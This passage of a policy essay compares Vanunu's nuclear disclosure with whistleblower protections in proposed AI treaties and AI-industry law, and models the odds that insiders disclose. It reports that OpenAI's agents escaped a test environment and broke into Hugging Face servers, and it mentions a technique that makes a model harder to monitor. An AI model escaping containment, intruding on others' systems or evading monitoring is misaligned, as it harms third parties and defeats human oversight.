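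Rotblat's chapter names Vanunu once, in a list of people whom states had punished for putting conscience above national law. It uses him as an example of the penalties Rotblat wanted to abolish, not as a case of successful verification. Rotblat defended Vanunu elsewhere, saying at a 1996 conference in Tel Aviv that he was not a traitor and that the sentence did not fit the crime (JTA, *Nobel Laureate Calls on Israel to Release Vanunu from Prison*). Arms Control Wonk (2004) quotes him calling Vanunu a sincere whistleblower who "attempted to warn the world of a potential source of danger". His essay on the case, *The Crime and Punishment of Mordechai Vanunu*, appears in the memorial volume *Joseph Rotblat* (Braun, Hinde and colleagues, 2007).

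Other writers connected Vanunu with verification more directly. Wainwright's *The Imprisoned Arms Inspector* called him an unofficial arms inspector in the absence of any international inspection. *Vanunu Deserves Our Thanks*, an article from about 2005, presented him as an example of what Rotblat had in mind.

No nuclear disarmament treaty has used insider reporting as a means of verification. During negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, some researchers proposed a "Rotblat clause" to protect people who report violations, but the negotiators did not adopt it. The term "societal verification" has also shifted away from insider reporting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* is mostly about what outsiders can learn from social media, large data sets and commercial satellite images.

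### Proposals for AI agreements

In an AI agreement, the insider might be an engineer who sees a training run exceed the permitted size, or an electrician wiring an undeclared data centre. Much of the appeal of relying on insiders is practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year, whereas most of the other methods it surveys need years of research first. The proposed whistleblower programme would guarantee asylum and provide reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and the interviews would take place on neutral ground.

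An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), lists whistleblowers among the methods that can work without the suspected state's consent. Its precedent is the reward programme run by the US securities regulator, the SEC, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million. But those informants reported a company to a government that wanted the information. Under an AI agreement, the violator may be the informant's own government, which is closer to Vanunu's position.

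*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses that harder case. It describes six layers of verification, three of which monitor the chips that train and run AI models. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work, which depend on people. Because a government might watch its engineers and tamper with their computers, employees would regularly visit a building that the verifying side had secured. Visits of equal length would make it harder to identify who had talked.

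At work, employees could privately check what their employer had declared about their own work. An employee who had never heard of a violation might still notice that a declared project did not match the real one. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on what employees could disclose. Interviews would also reach people who did not want to talk but might struggle to lie consistently.

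Vanunu had no routine appointments with a foreign verifier and relied on a freelancer who identified him to an Israeli intelligence officer. Such appointments would have given Vanunu a safer way to report and might have prompted him to do so years earlier.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed legal protection for whistleblowers. Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article X protects employees, contractors, officials and others who in good faith give the coalition or a member state credible information about a violation. It also covers relatives and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. Members could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison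 these people or restrict their movement, and any contract prohibiting a protected disclosure would be void. Members would have to offer asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and help with safe transit. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement.

According to the commentary on Article X, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects an informant from his own government. The commentary cites the 1951 Refugee Convention and two American laws as precedents for asylum. A 1949 law admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Both laws show that a state will take in a rival's experts when it stands to gain. States are less willing to take in a whistleblower from a friendly country, as when Norway refused Vanunu partly out of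 support for Israel. A treaty duty to offer asylum would matter most in such cases.

None of these four AI texts names Vanunu when discussing whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues' appendix on whistleblower programmes again cites the SEC, and the precedents for Article X are treaties and immigration laws. Applying Vanunu's case to AI agreements is therefore an inference from the history, not part of the proposals.

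Article X would have voided Vanunu's secrecy contract and forbidden his imprisonment, but only if Israel had been a party and he had gone to the coalition or a member government instead of a newspaper.

A whistleblower's report could also lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at another party's request. The host country would have to admit them within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A web version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, requires only a majority, which on a council of two would still mean both votes.

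The coalition's technical body must protect the identities of American and Chinese whistleblowers, but it must also pass everything it receives to both governments without filtering. Article X does not explain how it could do both.

### The chance that someone talks

The claim that a large project is hard to keep secret can be put as a simple formula. Suppose that each of N insiders has the same probability p of disclosing a violation in a given year, and that each decides independently. One insider stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore:

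1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody knows p for an AI project, so the table uses 0.1 per cent a year only as an illustration. The two larger groups are the contributors that OpenAI listed for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed for Gemini, as counted by Baker and colleagues.

| Insiders | Chance of at least one disclosure in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 25% |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | 71% |

The result depends heavily on the value guessed for p. With 287 insiders, it is about 3 per cent if p is 0.01 per cent and 94 per cent if p is 1 per cent.

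The Dimona case gives a crude estimate of p, the chance that any one insider makes a disclosure in a given year. If 150 people had access to Machon 2 in each of 20 years, one disclosure in 3,000 person-years would put p at about 0.03 per cent. A group of 287 would then have a 9 per cent chance of a disclosure in a year. This estimate is probably too high for secret projects in general, because Dimona was selected as a case only because someone talked. On the other hand, Vanunu had no legal protection, and a treaty that provided it might raise p.

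It is also doubtful that insiders decide independently, since colleagues pass the same vetting, hear the same justifications and fear the same punishment. Suppose that in half of all projects the staff are so loyal that nobody will ever talk, while in the other half each insider's p is 0.2 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a disclosure from 1,254 insiders falls from 71 to 46 per cent, and it cannot exceed 50 per cent however many people join.

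The value of p also varies from person to person. Someone who worked on one component of a model may not know that the whole training run broke a limit, so N should count only people who know enough to recognise a violation. A government can choose its staff for loyalty and keep the group small. But the published lists of contributors leave out builders, suppliers and maintenance workers, some of whom might notice an undeclared data centre. And p can change over time. Vanunu worked at Dimona for more than eight years before he took his photographs, and his punishment seems to have made other insiders less willing to talk.

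The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone believes the disclosure, which achieves little unless someone does. Several Australian news organisations turned Vanunu's story down before the *Sunday Times* spent weeks checking it.

Automation makes disclosure less likely. AI models already write most of the code at the leading companies, and as they take over more of the research, fewer people need to know about a project. If a team shrank from 287 people to 20, the chance of a disclosure in the example would fall from 25 to 2 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain as managers, data-centre staff and overseers. They also suggest training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it. A few such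 people would offer some protection, but far less than hundreds of employees.

### Limits of the precedent

Rotblat expected insiders to expose a violation early, before a government could benefit from it, but Vanunu spoke only after some two decades of production at Dimona. Baker and colleagues are concerned with AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a disclosure that took years would probably come too late. Even if the chance of disclosure were a steady 25 per cent each year, the average wait would be about four years.

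Vanunu also did not expose a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Israel had never joined it. An insider in a country outside an AI agreement would be in the same position. Rotblat proposed that other states treat a refusal to join as a sign that a country wanted the weapons, and respond with sanctions and import controls. The United States did nearly the opposite in 1969, when it stopped pressing Israel to sign. In a country that had joined, an insider would have a stronger case than Vanunu did, because they could point to a broken rule and report it to an official body.

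Selection bias is the hardest limitation to overcome. One known success can't show how many secrets insiders have kept, because those secrets are still unknown. The same caution applies to Baker's finding that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. Even *Vanunu Deserves Our Thanks* concedes that there had been few other examples like Vanunu's in the 35 years since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

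Supporters reply that insider reporting can be one check among several. Wasil and colleagues compare verification to slices of Swiss cheese, with each layer covering holes in the others. If insiders had a 25 per cent chance of exposing a violation that every other check had missed, they would cut the number of undetected violations by a quarter. The benefit could be smaller, because a government that can fool inspectors may also be good at keeping its staff quiet. But the layers can also strengthen each other. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to defeat the monitoring of its chips would need engineers and technicians, any of whom could report it. Scher and colleagues add that the possibility of a whistleblower may deter some violations.

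This reply is fairly convincing if a report can lead to an inspection. Vanunu's 1986 disclosure could not lead to one, because no inspector had the right to enter Dimona.

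## Whistleblower protection for employees of AI companies

An employee of an AI company who sees something dangerous, which will rarely be a breach of a treaty, often needs to know whether they can tell a manager, a regulator or a journalist without losing their job. Under most whistleblower laws, that depends on who makes the disclosure, what it is about, who receives it, what the person had reason to believe, and what remedy the law offers if the employer retaliates. Someone whose disclosure fails on any of the first four points cannot use the remedy.

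### Vanunu's position and the AI employee's

Vanunu had left Dimona by the time he spoke to the *Sunday Times*, so a law that covered only current staff would not have protected him. In AI, outside evaluators are the people most likely to be left unprotected. Companies let independent organisations test their models before release, often through a partnership rather than a paid contract. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that a researcher at such an organisation might see a company misreport test results without being the company's employee or contractor.

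Whistleblower protection is harder to get when the danger disclosed is legal. Vanunu did not claim that Dimona had broken Israeli law, and an AI system can also be dangerous without breaking any law.

The largest difference is who can receive the report. The Israeli officials with authority over Dimona were themselves keeping its secret, whereas an AI employee in California can report to the state's attorney general, who has no stake in the company's secrets.

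Whistleblower laws generally require a reasonable belief rather than proof, which protects people who make honest mistakes. That standard would have suited Vanunu's case, since he was mostly right about what he had seen himself.

Vanunu and AI employees also face very different risks. Vanunu faced a state and its secrecy law, and went to prison. An AI employee usually risks dismissal, lost equity and a lawsuit over confidentiality, all of which a court can remedy with money or reinstatement. The sums are still large enough to keep people quiet. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Some laws award double back pay to employees who win. If a court counted only the cash part of an engineer's pay, doubling it would give 86 to 112 per cent of the normal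 total, which would do little more than replace the missing equity. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover equity anyway, but want the law to say so explicitly. They also note that foreign engineers can lose their visas along with their jobs, which makes it hard to stay and fight a case.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Felsberg's *Senate Bill 53* describes it as a comprehensive framework for advanced AI. Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not punish a covered employee for making certain reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or use a contract to prevent those reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has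 violated the state's frontier AI law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) puts the threshold for such a risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to the company's directors.

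SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not qualify, and a technician with a production job like Vanunu's would not. The engineer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, excludes contractors and protects only reports of illegal conduct.

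The European Union passed its whistleblower directive in 2019, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they may go to the authorities without telling their employer first. If the employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that it had another reason. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities has little chance of working. The directive applies through the national laws of member states, so it probably gives little protection to an engineer in San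 Francisco.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager able to deal with the problem. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial if the department had not decided within 180 days. Companies could not use contracts to waive these rights or force employees into arbitration.

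The Senate bill went to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day it was introduced. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* records a companion bill introduced in the House that same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action on the Senate bill by June 2026, and only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. Neither bill had become law by July 2026, when Gitau and colleagues were still proposing amendments.

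| | Vanunu in 1986 | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Former technician | Employees responsible for safety risks | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| Subject | Secret weapons work | Catastrophic risk; breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breach of the AI Act | Breach of federal law; badly handled danger; weak security |
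| Recipient | Foreign newspaper | Attorney general, federal authorities, some colleagues | Employer, authorities; the public as a last resort | Regulators, police, Congress, managers |
| Belief | Good faith was no defence | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Remedy | None | Lawsuit, with legal fees if successful | Compensation; employer must justify a dismissal | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

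### Dangers that break no law

Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or regulatory breaches. That works in banking, where rules cover almost everything. But an employee of an AI company may believe that a model could help someone build a weapon, or that the company can no longer tell what its systems are doing, and find that no rule forbids either. A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not stop the company from firing that employee for speaking up.

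Creating more legal duties could narrow the gap, because more dangers would then involve a breach. SB 53 does some of this by requiring transparency from developers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments covering loss of control and had not done so for its Astra models. If the group is right, an employee who reported the missing assessment could point to a broken rule and would not need to prove that the model was dangerous. The AI Act similarly obliges providers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

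The other way is to protect reports of danger directly. SB 53 does this only for certain kinds of risk, and only when the harm could exceed 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Ganz and Koch would rather protect reports of any danger to public health and safety, as New York's general whistleblower law does.

The federal bill has a different problem. It covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger", and Gitau and colleagues want to delete the part about the response. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that a company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence. This seems somewhat overstated, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. The employee would need only a good reason to think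 the response was inadequate. But nobody knows what an appropriate response is to a danger the industry has never faced, and a company's lawyers could argue about that for years. Deleting the phrase would avoid that dispute and have little downside.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and asked companies to set up anonymous channels to their boards, to regulators and to independent experts. They also asked companies not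 to retaliate against people who went public after those channels had failed. SB 53 and the federal bill include a ban on gagging contracts, but not the protection for going public.

OpenAI had also fired two researchers that spring for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models. By his account, summarised by Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, he received an official warning for sharing it with the board after a security incident. The federal bill would cover the memo's subject, since it protects reports of security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI. It is less clear whether the bill would protect sharing the memo with the board, because the internal recipients it lists are supervisors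 and others "working for the employer", and an outside director may be neither.

### The October 2026 dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October the company said they had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. It also described a pattern of misconduct by all three, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

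The dismissals followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was the technical contact and wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." He says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

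Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that she had been given the access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that humans can follow what the models are doing. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

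The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on information. Korbak and Balesni did share information with outsiders, but say they followed the rules as they then stood, some of which the company was still writing during the METR investigation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies or the findings of OpenAI's own inquiry.

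The case does show the limits of the protected channels. All three worked on safety, so SB 53 would probably count them as covered employees. But METR, which OpenAI had brought in itself, is neither a government authority nor part of the company, so neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists it as a recipient. Balesni's discussions with executives come closer to a protected channel, if they concerned a covered danger, but his work with other companies does not. Korbak's case also raises the problem lawyers call duty speech. If an employee reports problems as part of the job, the employer can argue that this is ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want the law to rule out that argument.

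An employer's motive is also hard to prove, as Wang's case shows, because the employer can nearly always find some breach of policy, such as an email opened by accident. Under the federal bill, an employee would have to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. This rule would make OpenAI produce its evidence, but only if one of the three had made a protected report, and they mention no report to a regulator in their letter. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which it could do without any new law.

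Public bodies can fall outside the lists too. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon, who had warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, was to testify before the city council on 5 October. The council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. New York's whistleblower law protects disclosures to elected local bodies, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill mentions city councils.

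### Classified and government-run work

An AI employee's position is closer to Vanunu's when the work is secret by law. An engineer who helps an intelligence agency train a model may owe a duty of secrecy to the state as well as to the employer, and can face prison for breaking it. The federal bill would not help much, because it protects only "lawful" acts and has no provision on classified information. An engineer who gave secret documents to someone without clearance could still face prosecution. The EU directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

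Since 1998, employees and contractors of US intelligence agencies have had a lawful way to take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, and from there to the intelligence committees of Congress. But the inspector general often belongs to the agency that wants to keep the secret. The agency can also retaliate by withdrawing the person's security clearance, which can end a career in the field, and American courts are very reluctant to review such decisions. If governments take over more of the most advanced AI development, this narrower system would apply to many people who now risk reprisals only from a company.

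### Disclosure and dangerous information

The main objection to a broad right to disclose is that some secrets deserve to be kept. An employee trying to expose a danger could release a method for getting a model to help with a weapon, a training technique that competitors would copy, or security details useful to a rival state. People who make this objection can cite Vanunu, who gave the newspaper process details precise enough for two researchers to model the reactor 35 years later. The risk may be greater in AI, because a competent laboratory might reproduce a training technique within weeks, while a country that obtained the plans of a plutonium plant would still need years to build one.

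Something like this may already have happened. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique used in OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source and write that the leak undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on such designs. They do not say how, but a rival that reads about a successful technique has a reason to try it.

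Supporters of whistleblower laws reply that confidential reports carry much less risk than public ones. A regulator can learn that a company skipped a safety test without learning how to build the model. SB 53 names officials, not journalists, as recipients. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that those officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they share a company's report of a safety incident with other parts of government. A 2016 federal trade secrets law already gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, although it does not help when the danger breaks no law. Some disclosures also make secrets safer; Aschenbrenner's memo, for example, was about preventing theft.

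This reply is strong for a regulator with secure systems and trained staff. It is weaker for the federal bill, which would let an employee take the same information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress and sets no rules for how members store it.

It also assumes that the recipient will act. An agency may depend on the industry for expertise, share its political aims or simply not understand the report. Ganz and Koch describe the belief that nothing will happen as the main deterrent to whistleblowers, and they want every agency that receives AI reports to have access to technical experts. The agencies that handle retaliation claims can also fail. Gitau and colleagues cite a 2010 complaint by two senators that the Department of Labor's narrow reading of a corporate fraud law had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. The AI bill would send complaints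 to the same department, though the right to go to court after 180 days is a useful safeguard.

California offers some evidence on the other side, since its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as ABC News reported on 16 November in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). At least one recipient named in SB 53 is therefore willing to take on a leading AI company. But the suit came four months after the attack, which was already public. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. A confidential employee report during those weeks would have been a much better test of whether the attorney general acts before harm occurs.

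If officials might not act, the law could allow public disclosure as a last resort, as the EU directive does. American advocates have not agreed on whether to recommend this. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch advise against such protection because it has no precedent in the United States. The two documents appeared in the same month, and Ganz and Koch helped write both.

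A sensible compromise would protect an employee who reveals that a danger exists but not one who publishes the technical method behind it. Vanunu's case shows why this would be hard to apply. The *Sunday Times* believed him largely because he knew the process in detail, and it might not have believed a vaguer witness. The signatories of the 2024 letter faced the same problem when they kept their warnings general, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering few details. An independent expert with clearance could help by examining the details in private and then confirming in public that the danger is real. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that Koch runs, already offers a more modest service that lets insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

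Advocates of these laws rely mostly on American corporate law rather than on Vanunu, whom Ganz and Koch never mention. They cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. A newsletter from the same initiative, AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), quotes an American securities regulator's report that about 75 per cent of the people it rewarded in 2021 had first raised their concerns inside the company. Fraud is a favourable comparison because it is always illegal and its cost can be measured in money, while many of the dangers that worry AI employees are legal and have not yet hurt anyone. Advocates understandably prefer it to Vanunu's case, since they are asking legislators to protect people who report in confidence to the authorities, and he gave state secrets to a foreign newspaper.
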